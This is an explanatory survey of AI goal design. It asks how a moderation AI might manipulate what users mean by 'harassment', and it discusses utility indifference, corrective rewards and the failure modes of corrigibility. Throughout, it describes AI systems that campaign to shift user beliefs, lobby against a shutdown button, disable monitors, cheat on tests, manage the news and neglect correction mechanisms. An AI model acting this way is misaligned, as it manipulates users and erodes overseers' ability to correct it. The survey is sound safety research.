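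The AI can also change what a word refers to by changing physical causes, without changing how anybody uses the word. Suppose scrolling makes 1,000 users ill with what people call "feed sickness", and the problem is hard to fix. The AI introduces a flicker that gives 2,000 other users the same symptoms, and later switches it off. Because the flicker caused most of the cases in that period, "feed sickness" refers to the condition the flicker produced. No cases of that condition remain, but the first 1,000 users are still ill. The designer could prevent this by making the term cover every cause of the symptoms, but that departs from the usage of people who meant a single condition.

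### When later usage settles an earlier meaning

Jackman tells the story of the islanders to support temporal externalism, the view that future usage can help determine what people mean now. On this view, Edwin's first encounter with an aeroplane settles what he had meant by "ave" all along. It can also settle what a neighbour who relied on his expertise had meant, even if the neighbour died before any aeroplane arrived.

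Jackman's argument is aimed at people who already accept that a word's meaning depends on other people's present and past usage. He sees no principled reason for them to exclude future usage, because speakers take part in a practice that continues after they have spoken.

Jackman's example from zoology is "Grant's zebra", a name introduced around 1820 for a zebra native to Kenya. A few years later, naturalists gave a different name to a distinct-looking zebra from what is now Zimbabwe. They learned only later that the two interbreed and gradually merge in the region between. If they had explored that region first, he thinks, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. Only the Kenyan animals have striped feet, so whether someone in 1820 was right to say that Grant's zebra has striped feet depends on where naturalists went afterwards.

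Jackman doesn't discuss AI, but his view would cause a problem even if a designer anchored value terms to usage at launch. If people's usage at launch left open whether "harassment" covers pile-ons, later usage could settle what they had meant, and the AI's campaign could influence that later usage. A designer can avoid this by anchoring the word to people's recorded judgements of particular incidents.

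The view also challenges the counterfactual anchor. Jackman thinks that if a community actually splits and its two halves develop incompatible usages, neither half is entitled to say what their shared predecessors meant. A merely possible split doesn't have this effect. If users adopt the narrow meaning under the AI's influence, the split between them and the people imagined without the AI is merely possible. On Jackman's view, an AI that follows the imagined people's broad usage might then be following a meaning that its users never had.

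However, Jackman counts a later change only if the new usage preserves enough of what people firmly believed and how they firmly applied the word before. "Girl" once applied to children of both sexes, and its later restriction to one changed the word's meaning without showing that earlier speakers were wrong. Likewise, if people at launch firmly regarded pile-ons as harassment, a campaign that persuaded them otherwise would change the meaning of "harassment" rather than reveal what they had meant before.

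In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman adds that the view covers only changes with epistemic motives, such as a discovery about zebras, not pragmatic ones. The AI campaigns for the narrow meaning because that meaning is easier for it, which is a pragmatic motive. But users who accept its arguments may believe they have learned something about harassment. A designer who relied on this distinction would have to decide whose motives count.

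Jackman grants that many people find it implausible that what a speaker meant in 1820 could depend on what naturalists did in 1823. He also accepts that there may be no conclusive argument against a rival view, on which an unsettled word refers partly to each candidate and a sentence is true only if it is true of all of them. On that view, a threat would be harassment, but a pile-on would be neither definitely harassment nor definitely not.

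### Conditions that change what they test

A counterfactual anchor defines a fact about the actual world by what would hold under a condition that isn't met. *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (Shope, 1978) identifies a common mistake in such definitions, which is to overlook that meeting the condition could change the thing being defined. The blog post *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006) gives an example. Suppose people ought to believe whatever an ideal version of them would believe. The ideal version would believe "I am ideal", but that doesn't mean an ordinary person should.

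Philosophers have studied the mistake most closely in definitions of dispositions, such as fragility. On the simplest definition, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits C. B. Martin with refuting this approach. In a 1994 paper, Martin described an "electro-fink", a machine that makes a dead wire live the moment a conductor touches it. The wire would give a shock if touched, so the definition wrongly counts it as live while nobody is touching it. In reverse, the machine makes a live wire go dead when touched, so the definition wrongly counts that wire as dead.

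Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is physically identical to others from the same production line, so Lewis considers it just as fragile, although it wouldn't break if struck.

His remedy is to hold the relevant property fixed. A fragile glass has some property B, such as a certain internal structure. If the glass were struck and kept B for long enough, B and the blow would together break it. This is true of the sorcerer's glass, even though it would lose B before it could break.

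A badly worded anchor can go wrong in the way Shope, Martin and Lewis described, though they were not writing about AI goals. Suppose an incident counts as harassment only if people would have called it harassment had the AI not acted. In one month, the platform has 300 pile-ons, of which 200 would have happened anyway and 100 happened because of examples the AI highlighted. The AI also prevented 500 others.

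The rule counts the pile-ons that people would have called harassment without the AI. It leaves out the 100 the AI provoked, because they wouldn't have happened, and includes the 500 it prevented, because they would have. The total is 700 whatever the AI does, so the AI gains nothing by preventing pile-ons.

A version of Lewis's remedy works here too. The designer can ask whether each actual incident is harassment by the standards people would have had without the AI. The total is then 300, and it falls when the AI prevents a pile-on. But if an incident was possible only because of the AI, somebody again has to describe it to people who never encountered anything similar.

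The philosopher Crispin Wright suggested another repair, which Gundersen (2011) discusses in *The chameleon's revenge*. Wright puts the condition first: provided that the condition holds, something has the property if and only if people would respond to it in a certain way. Changes that the condition would cause then can't make the definition false. But the corresponding anchor would be "provided that the AI has not acted, harassment is whatever people call harassment", which doesn't settle any actual case once the AI has acted.

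### Uninfluenced people can still be wrong

Removing the AI's influence doesn't make people good judges. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He has to explain who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. Fixing the meaning of value terms by how people would have used them without the AI also relies on what people would do under some condition, but that condition is the AI's absence, which removes one influence on people's judgement without otherwise improving it.

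In a world without the AI, an advertiser might have run a campaign of its own, or users might never have heard from the targets of pile-ons. The AI would adopt any mistakes that resulted. It would also disregard any improvement in the word's meaning that it had helped cause.

A designer could combine the two conditions and define "harassment" by how people would have used it if the AI had not acted and they had been well informed. But somebody would have to decide what counts as well informed, and no survey could sample such people. The definition could also commit the conditional fallacy again, because an ordinary user may need to hear from the target of a pile-on even though someone who already knew everything about it would not.

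Lewis admits that his own theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed. The implication does hold if a value term's meaning is fixed by how people would have used it without the AI. If a scandal in that imagined world had left users indifferent to pile-ons, the AI's goal wouldn't cover pile-ons, and the people targeted would be no better off than if the AI had campaigned for the narrow meaning.

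## Compensating the AI so that it gains nothing when a meaning changes

An AI with a counterfactual anchor disregards what people actually mean by "harassment", even if they have changed their minds for good reasons. Compensating designs instead let actual usage update the AI's goal. Work on them began with the simpler problem that an AI unsure of its goal may prefer not to ask.

### Cake or Death

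*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each goal a probability of one half. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gets one point per cake if baking is the right goal, and one point per death if killing is. Before acting, the agent can ask which goal is right, and it will adopt the answer.

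If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because by its present values they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and one cake is worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one cake or to hear "death" and cause three deaths. By its present values, asking is therefore worth an average of 1, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

The agent's mistake is to judge its later actions by the values it has now. Armstrong corrects this by having it judge each outcome by the values it will hold in that outcome. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

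But suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, since it will bake one cake and value it fully, while staying undecided is still worth 1.5, so the agent again avoids asking. If cakes were the easy option, with three cakes available against one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would give up some value to get the answer, which is the same reason the moderation AI campaigns.

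Nothing similar happens with factual questions, because a rational agent's present probability already equals the average of the probabilities it might hold later. Armstrong requires the same of values and calls this "conservation of expected ethics":

E[P(u is right | a)] = P(u is right), for every goal u and action a

No action may move the average probability that a goal is right, a property that Armstrong and O'Rourke later called unriggable.

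As the chess example showed, this condition leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects to make three of whatever is easy, for a value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now a reliable source offers to say whether the right goal is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent can predict that the answer will be "the hard one". Hearing this leaves each goal at one half, so the condition holds. Yet the agent would end up making one of the right thing, for a value of 1, and so it prefers not to hear. Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay the same given any fact h, such as "cake is easy":

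E[P(u is right | h, a)] = P(u is right | h)

He didn't know how to design an agent that meets this condition. One idea was to start with probabilities for the goals and the facts and rescale them until the equations held, but he couldn't say whether this would work in general or whether extreme values would distort the result. He also suspected that the condition might be too strict to be useful. The policy counterfactual meets the weaker condition, but only by taking the goal from an imagined history. In 2015, Armstrong instead let the AI's values change however its programmers specify, and cancelled what the AI would gain or lose from the change.

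### Indifference to a signal

Five years earlier, Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had worked out how to do this for a single event. In his scenario, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. The AI can foresee this and take control of the detonator, or of the person, before it does anything suspicious. Its utility function is too complicated to correct directly, but programmers can modify it so that the AI values being blown up as much as not being blown up, and therefore gains nothing by taking control of the detonator.

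The modification uses a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always lets the detonation signal through but occasionally blocks it. Consider all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. They form a group E, which splits into E₁, where the signal passes, and E₀, where it doesn't. Each world w in E₁ gets a new utility:

u′(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two halves of the group. Worlds in E₀ keep the utility they had. Suppose that for one history, the AI's utility averages 0 if the explosives go off and 8 if they don't. Every world with an explosion then gets 8 added, so both halves average 8 and the AI gains nothing by changing the chance of an explosion.

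Armstrong later gave a simpler version. It pairs each world in which the signal passes with an otherwise identical world in which the signal was blocked, and gives the first world the utility of the second.

Either way, the AI acts as if it were certain that the signal would be blocked, although it knows that the signal will almost certainly pass. Armstrong preferred this to giving the AI a false belief, because "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms and a false belief in a very capable AI could have unpredictable effects. If the reset instead gave the blocked worlds the utility of the others, the AI would act as if the shutdown always worked.

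The event has to be random for much the same reason that the wire in Armstrong and Levinstein's design has to be noisy. If the AI could work out beforehand that the signal was certain to pass, the average utility of the worlds where the signal is blocked would be undefined (0/0).

The method doesn't require anyone to understand the utility function in detail. The AI can start with rough groups of worlds and divide them more finely later, because the two averages also match in any larger group made by merging smaller ones. This also lets programmers check that, in any group they can recognise, the average utility is the same whether or not the signal passes.

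### From a signal to a change of goal

After a change of meaning, the AI carries on working, but towards a different goal. The forum post *Proper value learning through indifference* uses an example about charity to show how much compensation such a change requires. A donor gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks that money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam can offer to give £9 a day to the malaria charity in return. By the donor's standards, the £10 given to Oxfam does as much good as £1 given to the malaria charity, so with the extra £9 the donor loses nothing. The right compensation is the value that the donor would otherwise lose by switching.

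The post shows that measuring that difference by the old goal, as the donor does, fails for an AI. Suppose the new goal is the same as the old one except that every outcome scores 10 points less. The AI would behave identically under both goals, so the change makes no difference measured by the old goal, and the AI gets no compensation. Its score still falls by 10, so it resists the change. If every outcome scored 10 points more, it would sacrifice up to 10 points to bring the change about.

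In the moderation example, suppose an AI that deals only with threats would score 1 under the broad meaning, compared with 4 if it had kept that meaning. The rule would give the AI 3 to make up for the loss, on top of the 10 it can score under the narrow meaning, so the campaign would become even more attractive.

The corrected rule subtracts what the AI expects to achieve under the new goal. When the goal changes from u to v, the AI's overall utility U becomes

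U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

- v is the new goal, which the AI now pursues.
- E(v | u→v) is the value the AI expects to achieve under v, given that the change goes through. Subtracting it removes the advantage of an easy new goal.
- E(u | u→u) is the value the AI would have expected to achieve under u if something had blocked the change for good. Adding it makes up for the loss of the old goal.
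- C is the total of the constants left over from earlier changes.

As with the detonator, the instruction to change passes through a random process that could block it, though the post suggests only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that it will.

### Why the rule works

Armstrong proves that an AI with this rule acts only on u before the change and only on v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

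After the change, everything in the formula except v is a fixed number. The AI can increase U only by increasing v.

Before the change, the AI has to predict what U will be. It expects v to be E(v | u→v), which is the amount the rule subtracts. The two cancel whatever the new goal is, even if the AI has made that goal easier to achieve. This leaves E(u | u→u), the expected value under the AI's old goal if it kept that goal for good. It can increase this only by doing what is best for u, so it acts as if its goal would never change.

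The AI therefore has no reason to prefer either of two new goals if it can choose between them without reducing u. One of the two could be u itself, so the AI has no reason to block the change. It also gains nothing from giving its later self an easy start.

Compensation has an odder effect on timing. Suppose the moderation AI can achieve a value of 2 under the broad meaning by removing pile-ons now, or 3 by first building a tool that will be ready next year. Although it knows the word's meaning will narrow before then, it builds the tool because 3 is more than 2, and then never uses it. Armstrong thinks this case is important because it shows that the AI doesn't plan strategically around the date of the change.

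The proof requires finite values, so either the utility functions must be bounded or the AI must be unable to achieve unlimited utility. If this holds, U has the same expected value just before and just after each change. However many times the meaning changes, the AI expects the same total as if it had kept its first goal.

The rule covers only the changes that the designer has specified. A commenter on the forum post objected that such an AI wouldn't resist a saboteur who altered its goal. The reply was that the AI accepts changes made through the specified process and resists all others. But the post concedes that the formula doesn't determine when a goal should change, and that an AI with a foolish criterion will make foolish changes. For "harassment", the designer might have the goal change when an independent yearly survey shows that most people now classify the 200 described incidents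 differently.

### The moderation example with compensation

Suppose the AI starts with the broad meaning and adopts the narrow one if usage narrows. The narrow meaning is worth 10 to it. The rule subtracts the 10 it expected and adds the 4 it would have achieved under the broad meaning, so its total is 10 − 10 + 4 = 4. If the AI has campaigned, it can achieve 1 less under either meaning.

| Policy | If the word stays broad | If the word narrows | Expected value |
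|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 4 | 10 − 10 + 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Campaign | 3 | 9 − 9 + 3 = 3 | 3 |

Without compensation, the AI expects 5.2 if it doesn't campaign and 8.4 if it does. With compensation, it loses 1 by campaigning, however persuasive it is.

An AI anchored to usage at launch has the same expected values, 4 and 3, but it keeps pursuing pile-ons whatever people come to mean by the word. The compensated AI stops once the survey shows that the word's meaning has narrowed.

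The adjustment can also raise the AI's score. If the word starts out narrow and people extend it to pile-ons, the score is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. Without the added 6, the AI would have a reason to argue against the extension.

Compensation also removes the AI's motive to press people for early answers, a motive that the counterfactual anchor leaves in place. A compensated AI works towards the broad meaning until the meaning changes, so it gains nothing from knowing the next meaning in advance. For the same reason, it doesn't prepare for the next meaning, even when everyone can foresee the change.

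### Corrective rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a later form of the rule for reinforcement learning. If the reward function changes from R to R′, the AI receives a single extra payment just after the change:

corrective reward = V*(R) − V(R′, π)

V*(R) is the expected value of following the best policy for the old reward from that moment on, so the formula needs no random event that might block the change. V(R′, π) is the value the AI expects under the new reward from the policy π it will actually follow. The proof relies on the same cancellation.

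In the wristband example, the robot can switch from the door reward to the bar reward once it has dealt with an attendee at the door. A wristband is worth 1 to the robot at the bar, but the corrective reward deducts that 1, so only the door penalties affect what the robot does at the door. It therefore judges attendees by their looks at the door, as it did with those penalties alone, and serves whoever is wearing a wristband at the bar.

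The same approach works when people change the AI's behaviour but not its reward, for example when a human moderator overrules a decision. Q-learning needs no correction, because it values each situation by the best action available there, whatever the AI does next. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the actions that actually follow, so an AI trained with it could learn to avoid situations in which people overrule it. Armstrong and O'Rourke correct for this by adding the difference in estimated value between the action the AI would have taken and the action that replaced it.

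### A factory that lobbies

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent whose situation resembles the moderation AI's. The agent runs a car factory. In each of 25 steps, it can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while using the remaining capacity to lobby. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people finish deliberating and press the button after the sixth step.

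The agent lobbied for delay in every simulation where lobbying had any effect. When a single act of lobbying could delay the decision by 1.5 steps or more, people never pressed the button.

Holtman first tried changing the rewards by hand. When an electric car earned exactly 2 after the button press, the agent stopped lobbying. At 1.5 it still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. A designer would have to find the exact figure before starting the agent, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would lobby them about that choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the idea that the agent can calculate the right figure itself when the rewards change.

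Holtman's correction adds what the agent would have expected under the old reward and subtracts what it expects under the new one. The corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps and switched to electric cars when people pressed the button. It did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman compares, which range from 0.2 to 5 steps of delay per act. But the simulated agent predicts its small world perfectly, so the result shows only that the correction works when the value estimates are right. The result also depends on the old goal containing no separate reason to hurry or delay the change.

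It also matters when the designer starts measuring the loss. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of utility indifference, in which an AI that is shut down receives whatever it would have expected once it had reached the button. The AI may still do better by never reaching the button. Similarly, suppose the yearly survey of word meanings uses up moderation time worth 0.5 to the AI. Compensation calculated after the survey would leave out that loss, so the AI would gain by getting the platform to cancel the survey.

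### Scoring only rare cases

The causal counterfactual, another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods, also lets actual events determine the AI's goal but doesn't compensate the AI. The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* explains it with a three-sided die and a button that switches an AI's goal. One side of the die, which almost never comes up, jams the button, and another equally rare side presses it automatically. On the third side, the button works normally. The AI can see whether the button has gone down but not how the die landed, and its utility counts only the two rare cases.

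For the moderation AI, the button could be a message saying whether the survey found the broad or the narrow meaning. A random device usually passes on the true result. With a probability of one in a million it sends "broad" regardless of the survey, and with the same probability it sends "narrow". The designer can give the two cases different weights:

U = 0.8 × I₁ × u + 0.2 × I₂ × v

Here I₁ is 1 if the device itself chose to send "broad" and 0 otherwise, and I₂ is defined the same way for "narrow". As before, u is the goal under the broad meaning and v is the goal under the narrow one.

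When the AI receives "narrow", it pursues the narrow meaning, because the only scored case consistent with that message is the one where the device chose it. It does the same when the message is a true survey result, because it can't tell the difference. People's actual usage therefore controls the AI in all but about two cases in a million. But the AI can't gain by influencing usage, because the survey doesn't affect the message in the scored cases. Apart from a constant factor, it expects 5.2 without the campaign and 4.2 with it, the same as with a counterfactual anchor.

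Armstrong and O'Rourke state the general conditions for this. The AI must be unable to change the probability of either rare event, and must never be able to rule out both. Once it is certain of the ordinary update, it must also be able to rule out the rare event that stands for the opposite update. In the wristband example, the rare events are the 1% of cases in which a human checks the attendee's ID. The robot's reward at the bar counts only those cases, in which the wristband is always right. The robot therefore has no incentive to hand out extra wristbands, but it still serves anyone who has one.

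Before the message arrives, the AI works towards a weighted mixture of the two goals, so it gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it knows which goal applies. An AI with the value-change rule would pursue only the broad meaning. According to the forum post, placing almost all the weight on the old goal turns the causal counterfactual into a variant of utility indifference. The post also describes faults in the design that arise because the AI disregards nearly everything that will really happen.

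### Rewarding the AI as if it had refused

The value-change rule needs two estimates, one for each goal. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses only the one for the old goal. Hudson first allows the AI to refuse any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. The AI then gets a new reward for each action:

reward = value of the action under the old goal if the AI refused updates + δ if it accepts them

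The bonus δ is small and positive. The AI receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action, and it considers only that immediate reward, because that reward already includes the predicted long-term value.

In the moderation example, if the AI accepted updates, it would earn 4 + δ without campaigning and 3 + δ with campaigning. If it refused them, it would earn 4 and 3 respectively. It therefore doesn't campaign, and it adopts the narrow meaning if people do. The bonus gives it no reason to cause an update, because it gets δ for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

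Hudson proves that an AI with the transformed goal chooses the same actions as one with the original goal when no updates arrive. The proof assumes that the original goal gives no weight to its own survival, that people treat the AI no worse for having the new goal, and that blocking updates by some other route leaves the AI at least slightly worse off. In one gridworld test, an agent had to pass a tile that might trigger a legitimate shutdown. The transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while other agents almost never did, whether they were trained in the usual way, given extra reward for updates, or forced to accept them. In another test, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

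Hudson also tried describing the transformed goal in the prompts of three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. They faced coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. The models disabled the monitor in 73% of cases when told only to pass the tests, and in 1% when given the transformed goal. With the transformed goal they still cheated in about 92% of cases, as expected, because the design removes the motive to avoid correction but leaves the original goal unchanged.

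The result is encouraging, but it comes from models that had the goal explained to them, so it doesn't show what training on such a reward would produce. The models could also disable the monitor in a single step, while a campaign to change a word's meaning consists of thousands of explanations that each look harmless.

### When to prefer compensation

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the policy counterfactual unsuitable when people need actual control over the AI. Suppose users debate for a year whether fifty rude replies to a politician are harassment, and decide that they are. If one of the AI's explanations started the debate, people might never have had it without the AI. In that case, an AI that uses the counterfactual meaning would disregard their decision, while a compensated AI would adopt it. The difference matters most when somebody has the authority to settle the meaning, such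 as a regulator who revises a definition and expects the AI to follow it.

With compensation, the designer also doesn't need to work out how people would have used a term without the AI. They can survey people to learn what they mean by it today, however long ago the AI was launched.

Somebody still has to estimate what the AI would have achieved if the update had been blocked. This is a smaller question than how a whole community would have talked, because the people and their usage are the same whether or not the update is blocked, and only the AI's goal differs. The estimate is still awkward to make, because users who no longer regard pile-ons as harassment might complain about an AI that kept removing them, or stop using the platform.

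As with the counterfactual anchor, the AI should make these estimates itself, because a separate system's errors can restore the motive to campaign. Suppose such a system underestimates what the AI can achieve under the narrow meaning, and subtracts 8 instead of 10. The AI then gains 2 whenever the word's meaning narrows. The campaign makes this 70 percentage points more likely, so the AI's expected gain is 1.4, which is more than the 1 it loses by campaigning. Any underestimate of more than about 1.43 gives the AI a reason to campaign.

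A counterfactual anchor is the better choice when the designer is more worried about accidental influence. If the AI's explanations accidentally narrow a word's meaning, a compensated AI will follow the new usage, whereas an AI with a counterfactual anchor will keep using the word as people would have without the AI.

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that designers can combine the methods, because the reward before or after a compensated change may itself depend on a counterfactual. For example, a platform could define "harassment" by its no-AI usage unless a regulator replaces that definition, and give the AI a corrective reward so that it gains nothing by lobbying the regulator.

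## Where compensation fails and the proposed repairs

A compensated AI acts on its present goal as if that goal would never change. This removes its motive to campaign, but also its reason to care what happens after the goal changes. Most known failures of compensation follow from this.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described several of them. They call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to correct it, and they study the simplest correction, a shutdown button. Their AI has one utility function for normal operation and another, which applies once somebody presses the button, that rewards shutting down. For a value term, the old meaning corresponds to the first function and the new meaning to the second.

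### Trading later value for a tiny present gain

Suppose the moderation AI keeps records of past threats. Under the broad meaning of "harassment", deleting them would free storage worth 0.01. Under the narrow meaning, the AI relies on them, and deleting them would reduce the value it could attain from 10 to 2.

| Policy | Score if the word stays broad | Score if the word narrows | Value attained under the narrow meaning |
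|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the records | 4 | 10 − 10 + 4 = 4 | 10 |
| Delete the records | 4.01 | 2 − 2 + 4.01 = 4.01 | 2 |

The AI deletes the records, and would do so even if it were certain that the word's meaning would narrow next week. The rule subtracts whatever the AI expects to achieve under the new meaning, so the AI has no reason to avoid a loss under that meaning.

Soares and colleagues prove in general that their AI prefers the action that is better by its normal utility function, however small the advantage and however great the loss by the shutdown function. Armstrong says that indifference requires this behaviour, though he grants that it may be undesirable. If the AI gave any weight to its success after its value terms changed meaning, it would have some reason to cause changes to meanings that are easy to satisfy.

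A designer can look for this failure by regularly testing how well the AI would do if the word's meaning narrowed that day. If the result keeps falling while the AI's ordinary score holds steady, the AI is using up things it would need later.

### Neglecting the debate that settles a meaning

Armstrong also concedes that an AI indifferent to its off button has no motive to protect the button, and may dismantle it for raw materials. For a value term, the equivalent of the button is whatever people use to settle the term's meaning, including their arguments and the yearly survey.

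Threads in which users argue about what counts as harassment probably attract a lot of pile-ons. Suppose closing them all would raise the AI's value under the broad meaning from 4 to 4.1. The AI closes them. Users then have fewer chances to persuade one another, and the survey collects opinions that nobody has had to defend. The AI had no reason to preserve the debate, even though it wasn't trying to influence the survey.

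Armstrong says that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. The obvious one is a penalty for closing such threads, but Soares and colleagues distrust penalties that work against an existing motive, because the AI will look for actions that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare such a penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. Under a penalty for closing threads, the moderation AI might leave them open but rank them so low that nobody finds them.

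A designer could also give the AI a positive preference for learning values. Armstrong says this would upset the balance of the design, but the designer could calculate by how much. For example, the platform could add 0.2 to the AI's reward for each survey that an outside panel judges to have followed an open debate. The AI would get the same 0.2 whatever the survey found, so it wouldn't favour the narrow meaning, but it would have a motive to influence the panel.

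Signs of the failure include fewer posts that discuss the word itself and more "don't know" answers to the survey.

### Filters that never learn the new meaning

An AI may also create other systems that ignore later corrections. For example, Soares and colleagues describe an AI that writes software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. The AI won't use any resources, even a little computing time, to ensure that the machinery stops when somebody presses the shutdown button.

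A moderation AI might write a small filter for each community on the platform. Copying the current definition of "harassment" into each filter is slightly quicker than having the filters look up the latest survey, so the AI gets 4.001 instead of 4. If people later extend the word to a new kind of abuse, the AI itself adopts the wider meaning, but the filters, which handle most of the cases, keep using the old one.

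Armstrong thinks a small change to the framework might solve this. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, are less hopeful, because the same compensation that makes the AI indifferent also makes it ignore the loss. They also ask how many resources an AI should devote to keeping its successors correctable. An AI that did this without limit might waste a great deal of them repeatedly checking the same systems.

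The designer can avoid the question for known filters by making them all read the definition from a file that the AI can't edit. After each survey, the designer can also test every part of the system on the incidents that people now classify differently. Any filter that still gives the old answers has missed the update.

### A correction that the AI may delete

The compensation is part of the AI's design, and nothing in the basic rule protects it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting this corrective reward. A moderation AI might therefore drop it for a trivial reason, such as saving computing time. It would then gain 3.2 by campaigning, as the uncompensated AI does.

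They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal:

corrective reward = V*(R) − (1 − ε) × V(R′, π)

Here ε is a small positive number, so the AI keeps a small share of whatever it achieves after the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect this to make the correction more stable and think the AI would probably still behave as their theorem says, but they don't prove either claim.

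In the moderation example, this adjustment can also stop the AI from deleting the records. If ε is 0.01 and the word narrows with probability 0.2, keeping the records is worth 4 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 10 = 4.02, while deleting them is worth 4.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 2 = 4.014.

But the same share gives the AI a small motive to campaign. The original campaign, which subtracts 1 from the AI's total, is still not worthwhile at about 3.08. A campaign that subtracts less than about 0.07 is worthwhile, however, and choosing which examples to highlight may subtract almost nothing. A larger ε protects better against waste but makes more campaigns worthwhile.

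A designer can check whether the correction is still working by recording the total score the AI expects before and after each survey. With full compensation, the AI expects a total of 4 both before and after it learns that the word has narrowed. Without compensation, its expected total rises from 5.2 to 10.

### Arranging for changes at convenient times

The value-change rule adds what the AI would have achieved under its old goal, and the result depends on how the designer defines "would have achieved". Soares and colleagues examine a version that uses the average over cases in which no change happens:

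- If the goal stays the same, U = u.
- If the goal changes, U = v − E(v | change, a) + E(u | no change, a).

As before, u is the old goal, v is the new one, and a is the AI's earlier action. The AI's expected score is E(u | no change, a) whether or not the goal changes, so it chooses the action that looks best when it considers only the cases where the goal stays the same.

In their example, a coin toss gives the AI 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the AI only watches, its expected payoff is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average payoff over those cases is 10, and the AI builds the arm even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

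A moderation AI could do the same with a word. Suppose that under the broad meaning it scores 6 in a quiet year and 2 in an election year, and that the two kinds of year are equally likely. Suppose also that campaigning by the AI always narrows the word, that nothing else does, and that campaigning lowers the AI's score by 1. The AI can campaign only in election years. If it campaigns in all of them, the word stays broad only in quiet years, when the AI scores 6, and the formula raises its election-year score to 6 as well.

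The original rule instead uses what the AI would have achieved if a random device had blocked that change. In an election year, this is 2 − 1 = 1.

| Policy | Average over cases without a change | What the AI would have achieved if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Never campaign | 4 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 |
| Campaign only in election years | 6 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 |

The first calculation also gives the AI a reason to take wild gambles. It could try a new moderation method that works one time in a hundred and make sure the word's meaning changes whenever the method fails. If people tended to narrow the word after a quiet year, the AI would try to stop them.

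Soares and colleagues call this behaviour "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. They think some form of counterfactual reasoning might prevent it. The random device prevents it here, but they point out that an AI using this version still acts as if it had false beliefs and may accept bad gambles.

For example, a supplier might offer the AI a bet on the device. If the survey result gets through, the AI hands over its entire computing budget. If the device blocks the result, the supplier gives the AI ten times that amount. The AI accepts, because its score depends on what it would achieve if the device blocked the result. In practice, the result gets through and the AI has no computing budget left. The designer can reduce this risk by keeping the device's output secret and forbidding agreements that depend on it.

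A designer who suspects that the AI is managing the news should compare the dates when a word's meaning changed with the AI's earlier results. If its meaning usually changes after a bad quarter, or one-sided explanations appear soon after one, the conditional average is a likely cause.

### When another AI gains from the change

Compensation makes an AI indifferent to changes in its own goal, but not to changes in another AI's goal. Armstrong (2019) illustrates this in *Indifference*, a LessWrong post, with two self-driving cars that train on an icy track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it, because they don't want it to learn to avoid ice. Each car then learns to win by pushing its rival onto the ice, and the rival has no incentive to avoid this because it is compensated.

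The same could happen on the platform. Suppose a recommender AI earns 5 when "harassment" has the broad meaning and 7 when it has the narrow one, under which fewer lively arguments get removed. The platform compensates the moderation AI, but not the recommender, for a change in meaning, and the recommender's own goal stays the same. The recommender can then gain by promoting posts that use the narrow sense.

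Armstrong proposes giving every agent a corrective reward whenever any agent's goal changes. In his example, the second car has a 0.4 chance of winning, which rises to 1 if it forces the first car onto the ice, so its corrective reward is −0.6. The first car's expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0, so it receives 0.6. Neither car gains or loses overall, so neither has a reason to use the ice. On the platform, the recommender would lose 2 when the word's meaning narrowed.

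The proof requires a definition of the best behaviour for several agents at once, and each agent has to estimate what the others will do. In a comment, David Manheim objected that an agent joining later could upset the balance, and that anyone who can calculate another agent's reward might be able to exploit it. He also saw no good way to detect such interactions without understanding the agents' motives. A rival company's chatbot, for instance, would probably never be part of the arrangement.

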